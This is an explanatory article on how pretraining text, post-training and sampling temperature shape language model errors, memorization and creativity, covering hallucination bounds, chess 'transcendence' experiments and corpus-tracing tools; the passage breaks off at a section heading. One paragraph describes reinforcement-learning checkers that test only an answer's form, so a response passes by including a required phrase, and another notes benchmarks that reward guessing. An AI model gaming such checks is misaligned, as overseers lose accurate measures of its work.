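# Human Errors and Human Creativity in Language Model Outputs: What the Training Data Contributes

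## How language models learn from human text, and what counts as copying or inventing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people and most of it from the web. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The initial body of writing includes encyclopaedia entries, proofs and novels, but also superstitions, wrong sums and confident advice from people who didn't know the subject. Because the model is trained on all of this text in the same way, it can pick up people's mistakes as readily as their inventions. It can also produce mistakes and inventions that no person ever wrote down. Before researchers can measure how much human mistakes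 and inventions contribute to the output, they have to decide what counts as copying and what counts as inventing.

### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a very low one. In practice, models use tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model writes everything this way, including sonnets and false dates of birth.

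Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs human text through the model, and at every position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that the writer actually used. The penalty at each position is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

If the model assigned the actual token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms); if it assigned 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

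That formula compares the model's prediction only with the word the writer used next, and nobody marks the sentences as right or wrong. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn some arithmetic from sentences that continue "The square root of 4 is" with "2", and can learn to associate professors with men from sentences that continue "The professor said that" with "he". Where a writer made a mistake, a model that put its probability on the correct word receives a larger penalty than one that predicted the mistake.

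The finished model still only supplies probabilities, and someone has to decide how to choose from them. Always taking the likeliest token (greedy decoding) gives generic and often repetitive text. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities gives more variety, but the many unlikely tokens together carry enough probability to produce a strange sentence now and then. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, written τ. The model computes a raw score u for each token, and the program divides every score by τ before it turns the scores into probabilities:

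p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At a temperature (τ) of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-token example, the most likely token then has a probability of 0.44. This rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10, all four tokens have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. The same model can therefore seem dull or wild depending on the temperature, which has nothing to do with what it learned, so a claim about how original a model is means little unless the temperature is given.

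### What post-training adds

A base model continues text, which is different from answering a request. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a good guess at what would follow such a line in a list of exercises. Developers therefore add further training stages, together called post-training, and Jurafsky and Martin describe three.

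In instruction tuning, the developer collects tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss, computed only on the response tokens. In preference training, people (or another model) compare two candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, such as school mathematics, and a program rewards the correct attempts.

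Human error can enter differently at each stage of training. One of the textbook's preference examples asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruit. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer is that all bottled processed foods in the US are called smoothies, which is false. This error enters through someone's judgement of an answer, and the false statement need not have appeared in the pretraining text.

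Reinforcement learning also makes models less dependent on human writing, in a more welcome way. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) observes that a system that learns from feedback on its own attempts does not have to mimic people and can find different and possibly better strategies. But the reward depends only on what the checker tests, and some checkers test only the form of an answer. For example, one prompt asks whether the government made up the moon landing, and a response passes if it includes any of the three required options, "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe."

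An oddity in a chat assistant's answer may therefore come from the pretraining text, the example answers, the raters or the rewarded attempts. The pretraining text's contribution is easier to see in a base model, but few people use base models.

### What "imitating the data" could mean

Suppose a corpus contains exactly ten documents about which city is the capital of Australia. Seven writers correctly name Canberra, and three name Sydney. What should a faithful imitator answer?

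An imitator could reproduce the frequencies and answer Sydney 30% of the time. It could go with the majority and always answer Canberra. Or it could work out what sort of writer the prompt suggests and answer as that writer would. Suppose six of the ten documents are reference works, all correct, and the other four are travel forum posts, one right and three wrong. An imitator that matches the writer never answers Sydney after an encyclopaedia heading, but does so three times in four after something that looks like a forum thread.

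Matching frequencies and matching the writer overlap. The writer-matching imitator is still wrong 30% of the time when its prompts are mixed as in the corpus, with six reference headings for every four forum threads. The cross-entropy loss favours matching the frequencies in each context, so the two are the same whenever the prompt gives no hint of who is writing.

Models give majority answers mostly because of the temperature chosen. When a model that has learned the 70/30 split is asked the bare question, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the share of Sydney answers to about 16%, and 0.1 cuts it to about 0.02%. After the forum prompt, a temperature of 0.5 makes the error more common, raising the share of Sydney answers from 75% to 90%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an error rarer if a minority of writers make it but more common if a majority do, and which writers form the majority depends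 on the context.

Developers use post-training partly to choose in advance which kind of writer the model imitates. They want it to answer like a careful reference author even when the question reads like a forum post. A single error rate can't show whether this has worked, because a model that is wrong at random in 30% of its answers can get the same score as one that is wrong only on casually worded questions.

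### Five outputs that are easy to confuse

Each of the following could come from a model whose training text included the ten documents.

| Kind of output | What the corpus contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative falsehood | The same false claim, from several writers | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |
| Falsehood no one wrote | Nothing that matches | "Melbourne became the capital again in 1988." |
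| Memorized passage | The same words in the same order | A whole paragraph from one of the forum posts |
| New sentence, old idea | The idea in other words | "Australians send their politicians to Canberra." |
| New idea that works | At most the parts | A rhyme of the model's own that helps pupils remember the answer |

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because people often wrote it. A common example is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave that figure when asked a question from TruthfulQA, a test made of such misconceptions. Evans and colleagues argue that such answers probably come from success at the training task, because a model that predicts text well will reproduce a myth that is common in its training text, and a better predictor will keep doing so. They contrast these answers with GPT-3's arithmetic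 errors, which were failures of prediction that they expected larger models to correct. They call the argument speculative, and it concerns models trained only to predict text, which today's assistants are not.

Hallucination is a wider term than imitative falsehood and covers any plausible false statement by a model, whether or not anyone ever wrote it. The brain answer is therefore both, while an invented court case with an invented docket number is only a hallucination. Evans and colleagues offer one reason why models invent such details. People write "I don't know" about things they don't know, which differ from the things a model doesn't know, so human text is a poor guide to when a model should admit ignorance.

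Some false answers are neither clearly copied nor clearly invented. When researchers in Oxford asked GPT-3 for the closest supermarket, it gave the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That may well be true for some people in the United States, but it was false for the researchers. Such an error does not require a writer's mistake, because a model can assemble a falsehood from sentences that were all true where people wrote them. Removing errors from a corpus would therefore not remove every error from the output.

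Memorization is separate from truth, since a model can store a correct proof or an urban legend word for word. Producing the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is almost no evidence of memorization, even though it matches many documents, because anyone writing on the subject might produce it. A matching paragraph is hard to explain unless the model has stored it. Classifying near-copies requires a threshold. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, which deals mostly with image generators, counts a generated picture as memorized when its nearest neighbour in the training set lies within a chosen distance. For prose, the choice of distance is open to dispute, since changing one word can leave the meaning alone or reverse it.

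A search for matching words also can't separate the last two rows of the table, because it would misclassify a paraphrase of an old idea as new and miss a new idea written in stock phrases. New wording and new ideas need different tests, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

### Creativity as novelty plus appropriateness

By the usual definition, a text or idea is creative if it is new and also makes sense or works in its context. Runco and Jaeger's 2012 article, *The Standard Definition of Creativity*, calls these two requirements originality and effectiveness. Effectiveness can mean "usefulness, fit, or appropriateness", as quoted in *The Language of Creativity*.

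Creativity requires both novelty and appropriateness. At a very high temperature, any model will produce token sequences that nobody has seen before, but nearly all of them will be gibberish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that Kant allowed for "original nonsense". Conversely, a forger of the Mona Lisa, an example from *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, may have great talent but adds nothing original. The same article cites a 1953 definition by the psychologist Morris Stein, under which a group must also accept a novel work as "tenable or useful or satisfying" at some point in time. Appropriateness is then a judgement by particular people at a particular time. A stricter check exists for a proof but not for a short story.

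In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco explain that the definition is hard to turn into a score. If novelty and appropriateness are each rated from 0 to 1 and then averaged, pure gibberish, with 1 for novelty and 0 for appropriateness, gets 0.5, the same as an idea that is moderately new and moderately appropriate. They propose a weighted geometric mean, which raises each component to a power and multiplies the results, so that a zero on either component gives a zero overall.

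The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz had it first because, as another philosopher, Maria Kronfeldner, explains, Newton did not copy it. A person's biography usually shows whether they copied an idea. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the training corpus, which may contain an idea that looks new to a reader. An idea that someone published years ago could still be the model's own if no training document contained it.

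Something made from old material can still be creative. Boden counts combining familiar ideas as one kind of creativity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include Pegasus and Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system. So even if a model "only recombines" what people wrote, the combination may be new and useful. Some philosophers add that something is creative only if an agent made it. Measuring texts cannot settle whether an agent made them, but researchers can still study whether a model's outputs are new and useful.

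### Open and closed corpora

All these distinctions depend on knowing what a model was trained on, and outsiders usually don't know. Developers of closed models, which the public can use only through an app or a programming interface, do not publish the details of their training. Even developers who release a model's parameters often disclose little about its training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases, or groups of releases, against 24 disclosure criteria. In 27 cases, the developer had released the parameters but little of the material used to produce them. Of these, 23 met the criterion for stating the size of the corpus, one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets, and none met the criterion for making the data replicable. All 14 fully open entries met that last criterion, partly because access to training data helped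 determine which group a release belonged to. Developers can also disclose less about later models than about earlier ones. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and their proportions, but its later Llama reports give no equivalent breakdown.

Many studies therefore use models with public training corpora, especially OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Researchers can search these corpora and retrain a model after changing its training text, but whether the findings carry over to much larger commercial systems is debatable. The alternative is to study a commercial model and use the public web as a substitute for its corpus, which can mislead in both directions. A page on the web may not have been in the training data, either because the developer filtered it out or because it appeared after training, in which case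 it may contain model-generated text. A passage that no web search finds may still have been in the training data, for example in a book the developer digitised or licensed.

Even with the complete training corpus, a search can't show which text caused an output. When a model trained on the ten documents outputs "Sydney", a search will find the three writers who gave that answer. But training combined small adjustments from those three documents with adjustments from the other seven, and from every news report and airline page that mentions Sydney and Australia together. The model might have made the same mistake without the three. Finding out requires either retraining the model without them or calculating what retraining would have changed.

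## What the training objective predicts, and when a model can surpass its sources

A developer who cared only about the loss on the ten Australian documents wouldn't need a neural network. A table of counts would be enough. For every string of tokens in the corpus (the context), the table records how often each token came next:

p(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

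If 70% of the training documents complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", a model achieves the lowest average cross-entropy loss on that text by giving Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. Researchers call these proportions the empirical next-token distribution, and pretraining pushes every model towards it.

Suppose a program drew tokens from this table, starting at the beginning of a document and always using everything written so far as the context. It would reproduce the training documents word for word. Human mistakes would appear as often as they do in those documents, and the program would never write a new sentence, true or false. Real models do write new sentences, so their probabilities must differ from the table's in some contexts.

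### How closely trained models match the counts

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured these departures in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Izzo drew about 84,000 strings of 1 to 64 tokens and balanced the sample by length and frequency, because most long strings in a corpus occur only once and a purely random sample would have contained little else. For each string, Izzo calculated the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the table's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across all tokens. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common. If a model gave Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, its distance from the table would be 0.1.

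For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost perfect agreement. The closest matches were mostly templates and computer code. One was a question mark followed by the label "A:" on a new line, which occurs 5.9 million times in the corpus with almost no variation in what comes next. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence about how models reproduce beliefs or ideas. It also isn't the share of ordinary text that a model has learned perfectly, because Izzo balanced the sample.

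Agreement on the remaining strings ranged from moderate to almost none. Many of the strings with the worst agreement were rare. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the corpus, so the table gives the one token that followed them a probability of 1. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over many tokens. This describes English better, since a writer could continue the sentence in hundreds of ways, and it allows the model to write a sentence that isn't in the corpus.

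More surprisingly, Izzo found that among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model matched human text worst where writers' choices varied most. For these strings, the rank correlation between the distance and the unpredictability of the next token in the corpus was 0.81. The model did better when the context was longer. A model's probabilities are therefore an unreliable guide to how people's answers divide, even for a common phrase.

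Izzo tested three possible causes of the mismatch:

- **Position in the training text.** Pythia's developers cut the corpus into blocks of about 2,000 tokens, and the training program computed the loss only on contexts that began at the start of a block. A table built from those contexts alone should fit the models better, but it fitted them worse. The models gave nearly the same predictions wherever a string fell.
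- **Limited internal dimensions.** A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers (2,560 in one Pythia model), which might make some distributions impossible to represent. Izzo fitted an approximation with the same limit and no other, and it came far closer to the table than any trained model. It had to fit only the sample, however, whereas training involved about 300 billion predictions.
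- **Chance.** Models also differ because their starting parameters and the order of their training data are random. In the larger models, two training runs differed less from each other than from the table, so most of the departure was systematic.

These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and Pythia's developers set the starting parameters of the two largest incorrectly. The comparison also covers only one token at a time and only contexts that occur in the corpus. For any other context, including most long prompts from users, the count in the denominator is zero, so the table gives no prediction.

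### Why clean data would still produce errors

The table's other weakness is that it gives new sentences a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy loss on any new sentence is infinite. A model that predicts new text well has to assign some probability to statements that its corpus doesn't contain, and often it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on hallucination from this problem. They made their setting as favourable to the model as they could. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule would let anyone work them out, for example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

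Suppose the corpus contains a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. Then about half of the next posts from the same source will report lunches that are missing from the corpus. This follows from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new.

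Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is roughly calibrated. If one takes all the statements to which a calibrated model gives the same probability, their total probability matches their share of what people actually write. Such a model has to devote about half of its output to lunches outside the corpus. But for every unreported lunch that someone did eat, there are a vast number that nobody ate, so nearly all of that half will be false. For n training documents, the bound is

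hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

and it holds for at least 99% of training sets. With a million posts, the last term is 0.007. The ratio in the third term is also tiny for lunches, so a well-calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it reported. Nobody made a mistake in the training text.

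The argument requires that all statements missing from the corpus are, on average, equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about what someone ate for lunch but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new numbers. The bound is also weak for facts that appear many times, such as the titles of books and articles. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented references or wrong sums, and that those errors must have other causes, such as a model being too small to store all the necessary information.

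Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a badly calibrated model can avoid the bound only if it also stops making statements that are missing from its training data. They call the probability of such statements the innovation rate. Under the same assumptions about truth, a model that keeps making such statements will hallucinate with high probability, however large its training corpus is.

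This close link between innovation and hallucination depends partly on definitions. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. A correct new theorem from a model trained on Wikipedia would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia would never have contained it. The bound is also not a formula for predicting a particular model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an attempt to fit exact weights for one-off facts and miscalibration, in which the weights changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

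### Recognising errors and producing them

Kalai and Vempala's bound covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to errors of any kind, including spelling mistakes and wrong counts, by comparing text generation with a yes-or-no test. Half of the test items are valid strings drawn from the training distribution. The other half are errors drawn at random from a list of E plausible ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: it accepts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The result is

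error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid strings. To find δ, one adds up the probabilities of all the strings that the model accepts, first under the model and then under the training distribution, and takes the difference.

To prove the bound, suppose the model wrongly accepts a fraction x of the errors. Each of these xE errors has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces one of them with a probability above x. Suppose also that it wrongly rejects valid strings that make up a share y of the training distribution. The training data contain no errors, so the accepted strings have a total probability of 1 − y under the training distribution and at most 1 − y + δ under the model. That leaves at least y − δ for rejected strings. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/E, so rejected valid strings account for at most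 V/E of this, and rejected errors account for the rest. The model's total error rate is therefore at least x + y − V/E − δ. Since errors and valid strings each make up half of the test, x + y is twice the misclassification rate.

Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small. If the accepted strings had too much or too little total probability, training could lower the loss by scaling all their probabilities down or up.

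Birthdays are a simple case because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Their full bound for arbitrary facts also covers prompts and allows the answer "I don't know". With N training examples, it is

error rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

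and it holds with at least 99% probability. For the 20% example and 100 million training examples, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound says nothing.

Some errors arise because a model is poorly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. A model can make this mistake even if no one miscounted the letters in its training data.

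Kalai and colleagues list copied human errors under "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyze them formally. They note only that models replicate errors from training data and that noisy data may raise error rates further. Their bounds give a minimum error rate for a model trained on a corpus with no mistakes, so they can't be used to calculate how much human mistakes add.

They also don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, but few users would mind. Post-training can move a model in this direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

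Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from going further. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a guess with 10% confidence would lose eight points on average.

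### Discoveries also come from outside the corpus

In science, some untested claims are much more plausible than others. A chemist who knows thousands of compounds, for example, can make a reasonable guess at another one. If every statement outside the corpus were equally likely to be true, a model would almost never discover anything.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) divide the statements missing from the corpus into a frontier of plausible candidates and a much larger set of arbitrary ones, nearly all false. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β, so the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations there must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, for example, a model will produce between four and nine falsehoods on the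 frontier for each discovery.

The share of facts that appear once limits discoveries as well as hallucinations. Leaving aside a small sampling term,

expected probability of a discovery ≤ β × (share of facts that appear once + miscalibration)

A matching lower bound also depends on how much of the model's new output falls on the frontier. If all the new output is arbitrary statements, the lower bound is zero, and the theory again predicts little except hallucination.

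Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on datasets with different shares of one-off facts. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. An output counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. More one-off facts led to more discoveries in both model families they tried. The relationship was weaker when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated.

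These results were new to the model, but somebody else had already found each of them. Still, if the finding holds more widely, removing rare facts from a corpus to reduce hallucination may also lead a model to make fewer discoveries.

### How temperature can remove errors or multiply them

A model can go beyond its sources by producing new statements. It can also do better than the people who wrote its training text by making fewer of their mistakes, even if everything it writes is something at least one of them could have written.

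This can happen simply because of the temperature setting. Dividing the raw scores by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(i) = p(i)^(1/τ) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/τ)

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose chess players in some position choose the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly chooses the right move with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. If instead 60% of players choose the same wrong move and 40% choose the right one, the model chooses the right move with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%.

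| Temperature | 60% right, errors spread over four moves | 30% right, errors spread over seven moves | 40% right, errors all on one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 56% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 92% | 16% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 2% |

The middle column shows that the model can be almost always right even when most players are wrong, because more players only have to choose the right move than any single wrong one. So the proportion of errors in the training text matters less than whether people make the same error. Experiments with planted errors test this directly.

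### When a chess model outplayed its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform everyone whose behaviour it learned to predict. They call these people experts, whatever their skill level. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator behaves like an average of the experts. If every expert is equally likely to have produced any given example, the imitator's score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature shifts the output towards the most common choice, as in a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always making the most common choice would beat the best expert.

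Their theory allows this even with a single expert. A player might sometimes pick a move at random but otherwise play perfectly. Because the random moves rarely coincide, a low-temperature imitation of this player would make fewer mistakes than the player does.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. They capped player ratings in each training set at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only written lists of moves, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

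At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources. Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a small number of positions. For the 1000-rated model, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of that model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from about 23% to 30%. These results fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then lose to a blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

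Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training games were not varied enough. Random mistakes may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. As the researchers expected, players' choices of move in the same position varied less as the rating cap rose, although they could measure this only for positions that occurred often, mostly in openings and endgames. The failure could also be due to the models' size. All three were the same size, and none got far beyond 1500, so a limit on what a network of that size can learn would have produced the same pattern.

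Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They say the improvement comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not.

### Learning from people who know different things

People often make the same error, such as when many who know little about Australia name the same wrong city as its capital. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources.

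One is "skill selection", in which the model relies on whoever usually writes about a subject. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. Each scores 60% on a test divided equally between the two fields. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. But if the lawyer writes nine-tenths of the legal text and the cryptographer nine-tenths of the text on cryptography, the model, still at a temperature of 1, scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, which is higher than either expert. Zhang and colleagues' proof that a model could not outperform its experts at this temperature assumed that the experts wrote equally often about everything.

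The other is "skill generalization", in which a model combines facts from several sources, none of which had them all. If one person knows where a singer was born and another knows who the mayor of that town is, a model trained on both people's writing might be able to name the mayor of the singer's birthplace.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three in an invented world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that a model could not have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each with their own gaps and errors, then wrote short paragraphs about this world.

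In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts, a small model (GPT-2) answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

To test skill selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and gave each expert knowledge of either 1% or 10% of all the facts. The models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects. Large numbers of confident amateurs on the web would therefore weaken skill selection, most of all on the subjects they like to discuss.

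Skill generalization was much harder. A model with a billion parameters had learned almost all of the individual facts but answered only 34% of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a crude guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the result to 37%. Accuracy exceeded 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, but that splits the question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

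In these experiments, the false beliefs were independent by design and the sentences followed fixed templates. The results show that ordinary next-token training can produce all three effects, but not how much each contributes to a commercial model's ability. Abreu and colleagues also note that their taxonomy doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Does prediction require more than imitation?

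These theories concern how good a model's answers are compared with its sources' answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, instead considered how hard the training task is. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argued that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

He gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. If the primes have four digits, there are 1,061 possibilities. A model that recognised the pattern but couldn't factor might spread its probability evenly over them, for a total loss of about 7.0 on the first prime. A model that could factor would only be unsure which of the two primes came first, so its loss would be about 0.7.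 Training would reward the second model even if the person who made the list couldn't have factored the products.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientific paper's results section reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. A person may spend an hour on a verse that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes, arguing that an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors convincingly doesn't have to be as error-prone as they are.

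The loss can therefore reward predictive ability beyond that of humans. Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion, that GPT models are predictors rather than imitators. One commenter objected that his post establishes only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of system the training produces. The same commenter said that Yudkowsky's replies defended only the narrower claim that being human is not enough to solve the task. That claim is sound, but rewarding better prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will achieve it. For example, the Pythia models' predictions were still far from the counts for many strings in their own training text.

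Even a nearly perfect predictor could write badly. Another reader quotes the post's last line, *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, and then distinguishes the predictor from the system that results when a program repeatedly samples from its predictions. For example, a pupil who always forgets to carry will write that 47 + 38 is 75. After a few such sums on a worksheet, a good predictor will give the pupil's next wrong answer a high probability. It may also be able to work out that the correct answer is 85, and may even need to know how addition works to identify the pupil's mistake, but none of this will appear in the output if the model is continuing the worksheet.

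A low loss is therefore evidence of what a model can infer about the people and events behind a text. Whether it gives the best answer it can work out depends on the context and post-training. The first commenter considered the debate academic by 2024 because developers had begun to add synthetic data and human feedback. Reinforcement learning can now also reward solutions that no person wrote. But these methods usually start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict both the pupil's 75 and the teacher's 85.

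## Searching the training corpus for the model's own words

The most direct way to find out whether a model has copied a sentence is to search its training corpus for that sentence. Most text matches the corpus only in part, so researchers measure how much of it matches and how long the matching pieces are.

A 450-token answer contains about 100,000 stretches that might match text in the corpus, which may be several trillion tokens long. Scanning the whole corpus once for each stretch would take far too long.

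### How to search trillions of tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this problem with an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The string "aabaca", their toy example, has six suffixes. The indexing program sorts them alphabetically and stores where each one starts:

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
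| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

Suffixes that begin with the same letters are now next to each other. To count how often "a" occurs, the program only has to find the first and last suffixes that begin with it. These are at ranks 1 and 4, so "a" occurs four times. The program finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. In a sorted list of 5 trillion entries, each search would take only about 43 halvings.

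The real index uses tokens instead of letters and takes up seven bytes of disk space per token. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens. On one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the program takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count the occurrences of a sequence of any length.

A model's complete answer is almost never in the corpus, so tracing it takes more than a yes-or-no search. Researchers want the longest match that starts at each position in the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, found a way to get it with a single lookup. The program searches for everything from that position to the end of the answer. Even when this string is missing from the corpus, the search finds where it would stand in the sorted list, and one of its two neighbours must share the longest opening with it. In the toy list, "acb" would stand between "aca" and "baca". It shares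 two letters with "aca" and none with "baca", so the longest match is "ac".

OLMoTrace is a public tool that searches the training data of OLMo models for text that matches their answers. It looks for matches starting at every position in the answer and discards any that lie inside a longer one. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long matches and rare words. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each match and puts the ones most relevant to the whole conversation first. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, and the whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

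In one case, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A reader who didn't know the phrase might have thought the model came up with it.

The tool can also help trace false answers. If a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the same sentence is in the corpus, the model could have copied the mistake. But the matching page might be a quiz that lists the sentence as a common error, so someone still has to read the page. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is right.

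### Turning matches into a score

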